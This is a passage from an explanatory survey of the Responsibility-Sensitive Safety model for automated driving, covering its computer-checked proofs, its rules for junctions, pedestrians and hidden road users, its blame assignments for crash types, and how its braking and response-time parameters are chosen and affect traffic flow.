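Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. They modeled RSS as a loop that begins each round by comparing the gap between the cars with the safe distance. If the gap is safe, both cars may choose any acceleration within their bounds. If not, they carry out the proper response. The cars then move for at most ρ seconds before the next round.

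The proof depends on finding an *invariant*, a property that is true at the beginning and that every round of the loop preserves. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the invariant is that the rear car would stop behind the front car if it braked at b and the front car braked at B, both starting now. In terms of the gap, this means

gap ≥ v² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

At 30 m/s, with the example values, the right-hand side is 56 metres. If the gap is between 56 metres and the safe distance of 70 metres, the situation is dangerous, but the rear car can still stop in time. The original proof proceeds from one safe moment to the next, but the invariant also holds at every dangerous moment in between.

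A computer could in principle have finished the remaining algebra unaided, but this would have taken far too long, so Strauss and Mitsch broke the algebra into smaller inequalities. To show that the safe distance is minimal, they started the cars slightly closer together than that distance and let both behave as badly as the rules allow. The cars collided however small the reduction was.

They also derived code from the model. The proved version of RSS leaves many choices open, such as how hard to accelerate when the gap is safe. They replaced these choices with definite ones, for example always accelerating as hard as possible, and proved that the resulting program never does anything the original model excludes. A translator then turned such programs into Python, and a second proof showed that the translation preserves this property. This second proof treats Python's numbers as exact, whereas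 real computers round them.

In a simulation, Strauss and Mitsch tested a deliberately faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have responded. A monitor derived from the model raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the collision that followed.

The proof assumes that b is smaller than B, so it does not cover a follower with better brakes. It also assumes that the cars start at a safe distance and move exactly as the equations predict. The published text has some slips, such as ½a instead of ½aρ² in the formula for the safe distance. This mistake must be in the text and not in the formula the prover checked. For response times under a second, the printed formula gives a longer distance than necessary, which contradicts the theorem that the distance is minimal. For longer response times, it gives a distance too short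 to be safe. Anyone who programs a car from the printed formula will therefore get the wrong distance.

#### The Isabelle proofs

Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, used Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose proof assistant. They list the assumptions they find in RSS: sensors are perfect, no car mistakes one road user for another, and all drivers follow the same strategy and stay in their lanes. They also list the assumption that each car keeps its chosen acceleration constant until it next observes the road, with no interference from wind or slopes.

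They sharply criticise the original proof. They say it relies on the claim that if the front car is ahead at the beginning and end of an interval, and both cars brake throughout, they cannot have collided in between. This does not follow, because the paths of two braking cars can cross twice, as happens when the follower has better brakes. They also object that the proof mishandles the abrupt change when a car comes to rest, and confuses the response time with the interval between two observations.

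The first objection overstates the problem with the lemma as printed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare the cars' speeds as well as checking the beginning and end of the interval, and with b smaller than B this rules out a second crossing when both cars brake at their assumed rates. Other behaviour cannot make matters worse, because at every moment a front car that brakes less hard is at least as far along the road as one that brakes at B, and the rear car is no further along than in its own worst case. The original paper leaves this step to the reader. Crisafulli and colleagues themselves conclude that the theorem is true and only the argument needed replacing.

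Their replacement is about 700 lines long. A car with a safe gap may choose any acceleration between −B and a. If the gap is unsafe, it must choose one between −B and −b, again −8 to −4 m/s². This range would be empty if b were greater than B. The proof uses essentially the same invariant as the KeYmaera X proof, although the tools are very different. Both cars have the same maximum braking rate B, so the Isabelle proof doesn't cover a follower with better brakes either.

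Extending the result from two cars to any number of cars in a lane took only about 100 more lines, and here Crisafulli and colleagues agree with the original paper that the step is straightforward. It is easy because each car has to watch only the one in front, which is also why the limits are compatible.

The work also produced a variant of the rule, RSS+, which replaces the worst-case acceleration during the response time with the car's actual acceleration. The car may choose any acceleration for which the present gap is long enough, or brake at b or harder. This lets it ease off gradually as the gap shrinks, whereas under the original rule it may accelerate freely until the gap shrinks to the safe distance and then has to brake hard. The proof that RSS+ is safe took about 200 extra lines.

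How much RSS+ shortens the gap depends almost entirely on the response time. Crisafulli and colleagues compared a typical human response time of 1 second with 0.03 seconds for an automated system, for two cars travelling at the same speed:

| Response time | Speed | Original safe distance | RSS+, steady speed | RSS+, already braking at 5.8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 50 km/h | 33 m | 22 m | 8 m |
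| 1 s | 110 km/h | 90 m | 69 m | 38 m |
| 0.03 s | 50 km/h | 9 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| 0.03 s | 110 km/h | 40 m | 39 m | 38 m |

For a fast automated system, the distances hardly change, and the main benefit is a smoother ride. The shorter distances would be more useful in a warning system for human drivers, which could sound fewer unnecessary alarms.

Sideways motion, which the KeYmaera X proof leaves out, was the hardest part. Crisafulli and colleagues solved it for any number of cars side by side, but their proof has 64 cases. They also found that if they added two imaginary cars to represent the edges of the road, the same proof gave a strategy for staying on the road.

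Neither team's computer-checked proofs cover the lengthwise and sideways rules together. The no-collision theorem for a road with several lanes depends on how these rules interact, especially on which gap became unsafe last, and this interaction is the most intricate part of RSS. The proofs also omit the evasive clause, so they could not have exposed the conflict between duties towards two offenders.

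Each point where the Isabelle proof splits into separate cases marks a change in how the cars can behave, and software is likely to fail near such changes. Crisafulli and colleagues used these points to derive four types of road test, all with a gap shorter than the safe distance but still long enough for the car to stop.

#### Rules that must also reach a goal

A car can always comply with the basic limits by stopping, but stopping may be the wrong thing to do. A car with a failing sensor should not stop in the fast lane of a motorway if it can reach the hard shoulder. For such cases, Hasuo's group has developed a version of RSS that *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) calls goal-aware RSS.

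It uses a logic called dFHL, which adds equations of motion to Floyd–Hoare logic, a classic system for reasoning about computer programs. A statement in dFHL has the form

{A} α {B} : S

This means that if condition A is true when the car starts the manoeuvre α, the manoeuvre will end, B will be true then, and S will be true throughout. For ordinary RSS, A is the safety condition, α is the proper response and S is the absence of collisions. B adds the goal, such as having stopped at a particular place.

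*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains how the logic divides a complicated manoeuvre into simpler ones. If α leads from A to B, and β leads from B to C, then doing α and then β leads from A to C. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s has to change lanes and then stop at an emergency bay, braking at 4 m/s². Braking takes 113 metres, so the lane change must end at least that far before the bay. This requirement becomes part of the lane change's goal, and one can use it to work out where the lane change has to begin.

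The drawback is that somebody has to derive a rule for each driving scenario, and the number of scenarios is huge. Under Hasuo's definition, a car complies if at every moment at least one rule on its list has a true safety condition or a properly started response in progress. In the original version of RSS, the car must obey its limits towards *all* its neighbours at once, so those limits must be compatible. Hasuo's rules need not be compatible with each other, but each must take account of every vehicle that matters in its scenario.

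#### Obligations and permissions

The proofs so far concern what happens if cars comply. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) studies RSS as a set of obligations and permissions, using deontic logic, the logic of what agents ought to do. Engineers normally verify machines with logics of what must or can happen. If "obligatory" meant "necessary", every car would fulfil its obligations by definition, and nobody could state what a car should do after another has broken a rule, which is the subject of much of RSS.

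Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic in which an action is the set of futures that remain possible after the car takes it. The car "sees to it" that something happens if it happens in all of those futures, whatever others do. Each future has a value. An action is optimal if no other available action is better regardless of how the other road users behave. The car ought to ensure whatever all its optimal actions guarantee.

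They expressed part of RSS in this logic and found that its rules allow a car to facilitate an accident, which they take as a sign that the rules need refining. They also built a program that checks whether a given controller has a given obligation, and ran it on a self-driving controller from the research literature.

The result depends on how they translated the informal rules, which they stress involves subtle decisions. It is compatible with the other proofs, which show that some compliant action exists or that universal compliance prevents collisions, but not that every compliant action is a good one when somebody else is breaking the rules.

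## Extending the rule to junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users

The safe distances are calculated for two road users who share one road and can see each other. In a town, a car also meets pedestrians and traffic on roads that cross or join its own, and parked vans could hide either.

### Routes that cross

At a junction, "lengthwise" and "sideways" mean something different on each road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a side road that meets a main road at a stop sign. Relative to the main road, a car approaching on the side road is moving sideways at its full speed. At 10 m/s, with the sideways limits from the cut-in example, it would need a sideways gap of about 66 metres, because the formula uses a sideways braking rate of only 0.8 m/s². Drivers on the main road would have to slow down for cars still far up the side road, even though the main road has priority and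 those cars are about to stop at the sign.

RSS avoids this by measuring each car's movement along and across its own route, which also prevents contradictory steering duties where two roads merge. To check the sideways gap, it calculates the strip of road each car could occupy if it drifted during the response time and then braked that sideways motion. The gap is safe if the strips stay at least μ apart. Where two routes cross, the strips overlap, so the sideways gap is practically always unsafe and safety depends on the lengthwise gap.

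Neither car is behind the other in the usual sense, so RSS counts the one closer to the crossing as being in front. The lengthwise gap is safe if at least one of these statements is true:

- The car without priority can stop short of the other car's route, even if it speeds up during the response time and then brakes only at b.
- If the car in front brakes as hard as it may, the car behind can respond properly and still stay behind it.
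- The cars would reach the crossing point at different times, however they accelerate or brake within their limits.

The proper response depends on what kept the cars apart just before the danger threshold, as it does on a single road.

| What kept the cars apart | Who must brake |
|---|---|
| The car without priority could stop short | The car without priority; the other may drive normally |
| The car behind could stop in time | The car behind, even if it has priority; the other may drive normally |
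| They would have crossed at different times | Both, unless one can steer round the other |

Once both cars are on the same route and out of danger, the rules for a single road take over.

Priority determines who must give way, so the main-road driver can ignore a car that can stop at the sign. The basic duties in the table are compatible with the limits on a single road, because the same braking along the car's own path satisfies both.

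### Right of way is given, not taken

At traffic lights, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give priority to the route with the green light, then apply the rules above. They do not automatically hold whoever had the red light responsible, because a car can get stuck in a junction and still be there when its light turns red.

Suppose the ego car is approaching a green light at 15 m/s, and a stuck car is blocking its lane. The stuck car is already in the ego car's route, so it can no longer stop before reaching it. But it is in front, and the ego car needs 35 metres to stop, so the gap is safe until it shrinks to 35 metres, when the ego car must brake. If the ego car hits the stuck car, it is responsible despite its green light.

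Now suppose the junction is empty and the ego car is 20 metres from it. Another car approaches the red light at 10 m/s. The danger begins when the other car is 17 metres from the ego car's lane, because from that point it might not be able to stop before reaching the lane. The other driver has to brake, and the ego car may carry on unless that driver fails to respond and the evasive duty applies. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) describes a more cautious driver, who has right of way at a junction that looks clear but still keeps a foot over the brake.

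Hasuo's group has proved a rule for one manoeuvre at a junction. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* deals with a car that turns across oncoming traffic when both have a green light. The turning car's proper response is to stop as quickly as possible, and the oncoming car must brake once it sees the turning car in the area where their paths overlap. A program took a couple of minutes to derive a condition on positions and speeds under which this response is safe. The researchers then simulated 2,916 starting situations, each with eight ways for the oncoming car to behave. None of the 2,296 situations that met the condition led to a collision. Of the 620 that did not, 558 led to a collision in at least one simulation, so the condition is only slightly too cautious.

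This analysis covers one response to one kind of turn, so a car that speeds up to clear the junction would need a separate one. The result also depends on the oncoming driver braking for a car that has stopped in the way, even if the light is green.

Software has lagged behind the theory on junctions. Weast, in *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, lists junctions among the situations that Intel's open-source library handles. But *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* cites a test by Karimi and Duggirala in which a simulated car with the library as its safeguard drove dangerously at a junction. The paper attributes this to the library's use of what is essentially the following-distance rule.

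Because a car park has no routes to measure along or across, RSS considers the paths each vehicle could take, with a limit on how quickly a vehicle may change its rate of turn. The response is again to brake along the vehicle's own path. An earlier version of the original paper left such places out of its proof and called the extension "tedious but straightforward".

### Pedestrians

RSS treats a pedestrian much like a vehicle, with a route, a priority and a stopping distance. The route is clear on a marked crossing, but a pedestrian on a residential street might go anywhere, so RSS accounts for every direction there. Pedestrians have priority on residential streets, while cars have priority on faster roads with a pavement. Weast also distinguishes the two kinds of road by whether they have a pavement, since people walk and play in the road where there is none.

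Mobileye assumes that a person standing still could accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for 0.5 seconds and then brake at 2 m/s². For comparison, it puts the sprinter Usain Bolt's acceleration at about 3 m/s². In half a second, the person would move 25 centimetres and reach 1 m/s, then need another 25 centimetres to stop. The person could therefore end up 50 centimetres away in any direction, and an approaching car must be able to stay out of that circle.

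The circle does not limit the speed of a car that passes outside it. A car could pass 60 centimetres from a standing child at 50 km/h and still comply with the rule, because the calculation assumes that a child who starts moving will stop again within half a metre.

For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, Mobileye and the original paper give a safe distance of roughly 15 metres, supposedly with the same parameters, but the formula gives about 5 metres. During the delay, the runner covers 1.4 metres at the starting speed and another 0.25 metres by speeding up, then needs 3.6 metres to stop. A distance of 15 metres would be right for someone running at 21 km/h.

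The error affects who is responsible. According to Mobileye, a car should not enter a runner's path when the runner is within the safe distance, but if the car enters from further away and the runner fails to stop, the runner is responsible. If a car crosses the path of a child running 10 metres away and they collide, the car is responsible under the printed figure, but the child is responsible under the stated parameters.

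At a crossing with lights, the car has priority on green. It may assume that a pedestrian facing a red light will stay on the pavement, and it can drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out anyway, the car has to brake as long as it is far enough away to stop. At 50 km/h, that distance is about 30 metres with the example values for cars. If the car is too close for proper braking to prevent a collision, it is not responsible.

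In that closer case, the formal rules do not clearly require the car to brake. The car has priority, and the duty to take evasive action applies only if some manoeuvre avoids the collision altogether. A driver who brakes and hits the pedestrian at half the speed does no better under these definitions than one who doesn't brake, though braking could save the pedestrian's life.

### What may be hiding

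A wall can hide traffic at a junction, and a parked car can hide a child. The most cautious assumption is that every hidden spot contains a road user moving at the worst possible speed. A driver who assumed this could never pull out of an exit beside a wall, because however much of the road they could see, a car just out of view might be going too fast to stop in time. With the example values, a car needs 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h, 42 metres from 60 km/h and 411 metres from 200 km/h.

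RSS therefore requires the ego car to plan for the worst case, except for two kinds of "unreasonable situations", which it may disregard until it can see them.

One kind of unreasonable situation results from *unreasonable speed*. Regulators would set limits on how fast a hidden road user may be moving, lengthwise and sideways, depending on the place and on who has priority. The situation is unreasonable if the road user's average speed between the danger threshold and the moment it came into view was outside these limits. An earlier version of the paper suggests that on a street with a 30 km/h limit, the ego car might assume nobody exceeds 60 km/h. It could then pull out once it can see 42 metres of clear road.

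The other kind results from *improper behaviour*. Two road users are in such a situation if they could have got there only if at least one of them broke the rules. If the ego car cannot see one of two road users, it may assume that they are not in such a situation.

Assuming a maximum speed for unseen traffic can get a self-driving car through a junction. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) simulates a junction in the German town of Fürstenfeldbruck, where a house hides the road to the east. The simulated car assumed that hidden cars would drive at no more than 11 m/s, about the local speed limit. It slowed down significantly but got across. That assumption leaves no margin for speeding, and the real junction has traffic lights.

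Drivers must also keep their own speed reasonable. Someone pulling out from behind a parked bus has to do so slowly, because approaching drivers are entitled to assume that nobody will emerge from the side at high speed.

### The child behind the parked car

In Mobileye's example, a child chases a ball into a residential street at 10 km/h. The car's camera may not detect the child until the car is 0.3 metres from the child's path. Even at 1 m/s, the car needs more than 0.4 metres to stop. Mobileye concludes that a car prepared for such a child would have to drive slower than 1 m/s beside parked cars, even when 5 metres away from them, and rejects this as too defensive.

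The part about 5 metres depends on the mistaken stopping distance of 15 metres. With the correct figure, a child who starts 5 metres away has barely enough room to stop. But cars pass much closer than that on most residential streets, and the problem remains there.

Mobileye solves this problem in two ways. In its study of crash types, the car is not to blame if it brakes as required once the child is visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the child's. An earlier version of the original paper has the same rule and derives a speed limit from it. In effect, the car must be able to stop in a distance no longer than the sideways gap between it and the parked cars. With the example values, the limit is 1.9 m/s (7 km/h) when the gap is 1 metre and 5.2 m/s (19 km/h) when it is 5 metres.

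The final version of the paper lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step out. Suppose a hidden child does step out, and a car hits the child at 30 km/h before the car has had time to react. Under the rule in the crash study, the car is responsible because it was moving faster than the child. The final version of the paper holds the car responsible only if the regulator has set a stricter assumption for that street, for example because there is a school.

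*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) points out that the texts seem to contradict each other. It also calculates how slowly a car would have to drive to avoid such collisions, under the moderate assumptions that the pedestrian walks at 1.6 m/s and the car reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6.5 m/s². On a 50 km/h street, a car passing 1 metre from a large parked motorhome would have to start slowing down 20 metres before it and briefly drop below 1 m/s. In a narrow 30 km/h street, with three motorhomes only 33 centimetres from the car, a simulated trip took 29 seconds instead of 17.

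Even at a crawl, the car could hit a running child, or anyone on an icy road. Graubohm and colleagues therefore doubt that speed limits alone can solve the problem. Where there is room, passing parked vehicles at a greater distance helps more. The researchers argue that the public should debate which of these collisions to accept as unavoidable, and that developers should not decide alone.

### The stopped car behind the car in front

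Moving vehicles hide things too. Suppose the ego car is following another car on a motorway at 30 m/s. The car in front blocks its view of a stationary car further ahead in the lane, then swerves round the stationary car at the last moment.

To be safe against this, the ego car would always have to stay far enough back to stop for a stationary object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that it can brake at 10 m/s², which gives a distance of 30² / (2 × 10) = 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds of travel at 30 m/s. They consider this unrealistic because drivers commonly keep much less distance. Even 45 metres is a low estimate, because it leaves out the response time and assumes very strong brakes. With the example values, the ego car would need 126 metres, compared with 70 metres for ordinary following.

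The assumption about improper behaviour removes this requirement. If the car in front had kept a safe distance from the stationary car, it would have braked much earlier. As long as the car in front continues at 30 m/s, the ego car may assume that that car has enough clear road to stop.

When this assumption is false, the ego car must respond as soon as it sees the stationary car, with an evasive manoeuvre if possible. Whether that is enough depends on the braking rates. Suppose the car in front clears the lane 20 metres before the stationary car. With the example values, the ego car is 70 metres further back, so it has about 90 metres left and can stop in 65 metres by braking at the maximum of 8 m/s². But if regulators set both b and B to 10 m/s², the safe following distance falls to 11 metres. The ego car then has about 31 metres left, and if the neighbouring lane is full, it hits the stationary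 car at about 77 km/h.

### Collisions with nobody responsible

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear who is responsible for this collision. The ego car relied on an assumption that RSS allows. The stationary car did nothing wrong. The driver who swerved broke the rules by getting too close to the stationary car, but was not involved in the collision, so it is unclear whether that driver is responsible.

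Roohi and colleagues required a policy to assign blame to at least one party in every accident, and RSS fails that requirement here. A car that complies with RSS is still never responsible for an accident, but it no longer follows that another party must be.

The no-collision theorem survives because it assumes that everyone complies, including the driver in the middle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that road users who all follow the rules for hidden traffic behave as if they could see each other. The proof is an induction on distance:

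1. Two road users who are 10 centimetres apart can see each other, so they respond properly.
2. Suppose all pairs up to a certain distance respond properly, but two road users slightly further apart do not. They must be hidden from each other by a third road user between them.
3. The one in the middle is closer to both of them, so it has responded properly to both. The situation is therefore not an unreasonable one that the outer two could disregard, and they had to respond to each other after all. This contradicts step 2.

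In the motorway example, the middle car would have stopped behind the stationary one, and the ego car would have stopped behind the middle car.

The printed proof omits walls and hedges, which step 2 does not cover because they have no duties to anyone. The theorem probably still holds when they block the view, since drivers plan for hidden traffic moving at up to the speed limits in the rules, and nobody who complies exceeds those limits. A parked car fits the proof's wording, but it can comply without keeping a child behind it away from traffic. The theorem covers that child only because a child who runs out has broken the rules, and one may doubt whether children can be held to them.

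### Mobileye's test on crash types

Mobileye applied these rules to the 37 crash types that the US road-safety regulator compiled from a 2004 crash database. Hasuo describes the result as a comprehensive case study in attributing liability.

| Type of crash | Who is responsible under RSS, according to Mobileye |
|---|---|
| Running into the car in front | The rear car |
| Cutting in or drifting over, same direction | The car that moved over, if the lengthwise gap was already too short |
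| Overtaking or drifting into oncoming traffic | The car that moved over, if the lengthwise gap was already too short; both cars, if there was still room to stop and neither braked |
| Failing to give way at a junction | The car without priority, if it left the other too little room to stop; otherwise the car with priority |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist away from a junction | The car, unless it kept to a reasonable speed, braked as required and was slower on average than the person it hit |

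The study does not cover all 37 types. It omits crashes involving only one road user, such as those caused by vehicle failure, loss of control or a stationary object, and leaves roads without lanes to a later article. Its rule for hidden pedestrians is the one removed from the final version of the paper.

Mobileye did the exercise on paper, and most of the verdicts are conditional. In a real crash at a junction, an investigator would first have to find out how fast both cars were going and how much room there was, and the verdict would also depend on the braking rates that regulators had chosen. The study shows that the definitions are detailed enough to give a verdict on many common types of crash between road users, which the five informal rules could not do.

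It also contains a case in which RSS and human judgement assign blame differently. Suppose the ego car pulls out of a side road in front of a car that has priority and leaves it just enough room to stop. The other driver reacts too slowly and hits the ego car. Under RSS, only the other driver is responsible. Mobileye concedes that people would often put some of the blame on the car that failed to give way, but insists that RSS never clears a self-driving car that human judgement would blame. It explains that a self-driving car with priority always yields if it has to, while one without priority can merge assertively but safely. This is reassuring about cars with priority, but the ego car in this case has none, and RSS clears it even though people would often partly blame it. Shashua asked critics for an accident in which RSS and common sense disagree about blame, and this appears to be one.

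## Choosing the parameter values

RSS specifies formulas but does not set the values of their parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave these values to discussion with regulators, and Hasuo expects them to depend on traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle.

The guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the ego car follows at 70 metres, on the assumption that the car in front will not brake harder than 8 m/s². If that car brakes at 10 m/s², the ego car can respond properly and still hit it at 34 km/h. Assuming 10 m/s² instead would prevent this, but the ego car would then need a longer gap behind every car, including those that can't brake that hard.

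*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the extreme case. To rule out every rear-end crash, a car would have to assume that any vehicle it followed had the brakes of a race car. The paper calls choosing the parameter values a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness.

Choosing the values involves a tradeoff between two of Mobileye's goals, soundness and usefulness. If the assumptions are not cautious enough, RSS is not sound, because drivers whom most people would call careless are blameless under RSS. Assumptions that are too cautious make it not useful, because the car holds up traffic and can hardly ever merge.

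### One value at a time

The table changes one example value at a time, for two cars travelling at 30 m/s. The last column shows how many five-metre cars could pass along one lane in an hour if each kept exactly the safe distance.

| Change to the example values | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 m | 2.3 s | 1,440 |
| Response time ρ of 1 s instead of 0.3 s | 103 m | 3.4 s | 1,000 |
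| Acceleration a of 3.5 m/s² instead of 2 | 73 m | 2.4 s | 1,380 |
| Rear car's braking b of 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 109 m | 3.6 s | 950 |
| Rear car's braking b of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 31 m | 1.0 s | 3,010 |
| Front car's braking B of 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 81 m | 2.7 s | 1,250 |
| Front car's braking B of 12 m/s² instead of 8 | 89 m | 3.0 s | 1,150 |

The rear car's braking rate, b, has the largest effect on the gap. Raising b from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the gap by more than half, but the car must then brake at 6 m/s² or harder whenever it gets too close, which is unpleasant for passengers and may be impossible on a wet road.

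The assumed acceleration hardly matters when the response time is 0.3 seconds, but at 1 second, raising a from 2 to 3.5 m/s² adds 13 metres.

Intel suggests starting values for its open-source library. It takes the braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, but notes that modern cars can reach 12 m/s². It assumes that the ego car responds within 1 second and everyone else within 2, because the library can't detect whether another car has a human driver. With these values and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², the ego car must stay 116 metres behind the car ahead when both are travelling at 30 m/s.

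A human driver behind the ego car would need a gap of 182 metres, or about six seconds. If the ego car moves into a lane in front of a driver who has less room than that, the move counts as a reckless cut-in, and gaps that long are rare on a busy motorway. Intel itself warns that a car couldn't take part in dense traffic if the difference between its assumed minimum and maximum rates were too large.

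One remedy it proposes is to assume that nobody accelerates beyond the speed limit. For an ego car already doing 50 km/h in a city, this would shorten the safe distance from 41 to 26 metres. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h, which here is 25 metres. Intel rejects the bolder idea of counting only the ego car's intended acceleration, partly because a slope can speed the car up unintentionally.

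### What the gaps do to traffic

People follow much more closely than the example values allow, at least on fast roads. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports an average following time of 1.42 seconds on highways and an extreme of 0.44 seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a 1.42-second gap is 43 metres, and a lane of cars spaced that way would carry about 2,270 cars an hour. A lane of RSS cars could carry that many only at about 33 km/h. At higher speeds, the safe distance grows faster than the speed, so fewer cars pass per hour.

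On local roads the same drivers left more time, 2.07 seconds on average. RSS requires only 1.4 seconds at 15 m/s. Human drivers therefore leave more time than RSS requires in town and less on the motorway. A driver who always kept a gap of 1.42 seconds would comply with RSS only at steady speeds up to about 55 km/h.

The fault may lie with the drivers or with the parameter values. Many motorway drivers do follow too closely, and a rule that approved whatever they do would be pointless. But if a self-driving car leaves 70 metres among drivers who are content with 43, they will move into the space, and the car will have to drop back each time.

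Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) cite earlier findings that RSS produces long following distances and makes traffic less efficient, and they try to improve RSS for cruise control. Koopman and colleagues also cite a motorway simulation by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, which compared traffic flow under RSS and under human drivers for various parameter values.

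Mobileye's paper on throughput, *Vision Zero*, is more optimistic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare RSS with lower speed limits, which slow everyone down. Cutting the speed from 50 to 30 km/h makes a journey take 66% longer. They propose instead that an ordinary car brake mildly as soon as the gap to the car ahead becomes unsafe, and otherwise leave the driver alone. They estimate that this would eliminate roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes, assuming the system fails in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations.

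The paper does not calculate traffic flow, and gentle braking requires a longer gap. Suppose the system reacts at once and its braking takes a second to build up to 4 m/s². At 30 m/s, the driver then needs a gap of 71 metres, compared with 56 if full braking came instantly. The average highway driver keeps a gap of 43 metres, so the system would brake until the gap had grown by more than half. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect most drivers not to mind mild interventions. That is plausible on an empty road, where the system would seldom act, but in heavy traffic it would either reduce the flow or need less cautious parameter values.

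### Fitting the values to recorded driving

Regulators who don't want to guess can look for values in recordings of real traffic, but the simplest method is to match a rule that people already accept. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chooses b so that the RSS distance roughly matches the German half-your-speed rule. It uses a response time of 0.6 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking rates of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. At 30 m/s, these values give a distance of 53 metres, and the German rule gives 54. Hasuo's values give 70 metres. The distance here is shorter because the rear car is assumed to brake harder, even though the response time is twice as long and the assumed acceleration is much higher.

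Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, treat the choice of parameter values as an optimisation problem and use data from Los Angeles. Because crash recordings are scarce, they check the model against both safe and safety-critical driving, which requires few such recordings.

Two studies used the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded people's everyday driving. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) extracted 6,146 car-following episodes, including 223 near-crashes. They found RSS too conservative and changed the formula. They replaced the worst-case acceleration during the response time with the car's acceleration at the previous time step, if positive, and added a gap for cars at a standstill. They then built the original and modified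 formulas into two standard car-following controllers and simulated the episodes.

The modified version drove faster on average and left smaller gaps. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than they had been with human drivers. With one of the controllers, the modified version raised the average minimum time to collision in most near-crashes from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

The change resembles RSS+, the variant with a computer-checked proof, except that RSS+ checks the acceleration the car is about to use, while the Shanghai version uses the previous acceleration. If the car begins to accelerate harder, it will therefore travel farther during the response time than the formula allowed for. The simulations are encouraging, but the RSS+ proof does not apply to this version.

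In *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) took 200 cut-ins in which the time to collision had fallen below 3 seconds and replaced the human driver with a simulated cruise control, with and without RSS. With RSS, the average time to collision was 2.86 seconds longer than for the human drivers and 0.94 seconds longer than for the cruise control alone.

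Both Shanghai studies measure safety by time to collision, a metric that Mobileye criticises. The results show that RSS gives a car more room when something goes wrong, but not that the assumed limits on other drivers are correct. Ordinary driving is a poor guide to those limits.

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, illustrate the difficulty of choosing these values. They analysed almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each kind of behaviour, they used the most extreme recorded value as the bound. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the vehicle in front never braked harder than about 2 m/s².

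Any car can brake several times harder than that, but no driver needed to in those three hours. If a regulator adopted 2 m/s² as B, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² could follow another at 50 km/h with a gap of about half a metre, even with the correction for followers with better brakes. A longer recording would give a higher maximum, but most recordings don't contain the emergencies that the guarantee has to cover.

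*SafeCast* (2025) predicts the movements of road users. To be less conservative, it infers each road user's limits from their recent trajectory. This may improve predictions, but it would be a risky way to set a safe distance, because a driver who has braked gently for the past minute can still make an emergency stop.

### RSS and other models of a careful driver

Regulators also need to decide which crashes a self-driving car should be able to avoid. For this purpose, the Joint Research Centre compared RSS with models of an attentive human driver. *Safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi, 2020) simulated a car travelling at 60 km/h when a slower car cuts in.

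A Japanese driver model did nothing until the time to collision fell below 2 seconds, then reacted in 0.75 seconds and braked at up to 7.6 m/s². A model based on a new UN regulation for automated lane-keeping reacted in 0.35 seconds and braked at 6 m/s². The RSS car had the slowest response, 1 second, but avoided collisions in clearly more situations than either of the others. It began to respond when both gaps became unsafe, which could happen before the other car had entered its lane.

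RSS did worse than the Japanese model in some situations where the RSS car braked and collided with the merging car. In the Japanese model, the car didn't brake and the merging car ended up behind it. Ciuffo and colleagues call that outcome unrealistic and propose counting a crash as unavoidable only if it happens in both models.

The simulated car also did more than the basic rule requires, since it braked even when the rule required only the merging car to act. Its good results are therefore evidence for early braking, and only indirectly for the rule as Mobileye wrote it.

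RSS did less well in a later comparison. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) tested RSS and two UN models against the Joint Research Centre's own Fuzzy Safety Model. RSS and the UN models either do nothing or brake fully. The fuzzy model can also slow down comfortably when a risk is developing, as a defensive driver would, which considerably reduced the number of unavoidable crashes. It also classified situations from real traffic data best, and the centre had it included in a proposal to amend the regulation.

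The researchers were judging their own model, but their objection is fair if RSS is meant to describe a good driver. It is weaker if RSS is meant as a minimum requirement. RSS allows a car to ease off before the gap becomes unsafe, but its basic rules don't require it.

### What the road and the brakes allow

Braking rates change with the road, which would be a problem even for a regulator with perfect knowledge of drivers. Koopman and colleagues examine the physics behind b and B. The maximum force that tyres can exert on the road equals the coefficient of friction multiplied by the force pressing the car down. With a coefficient of 0.5, a car on a level road can brake at 4.9 m/s² at most.

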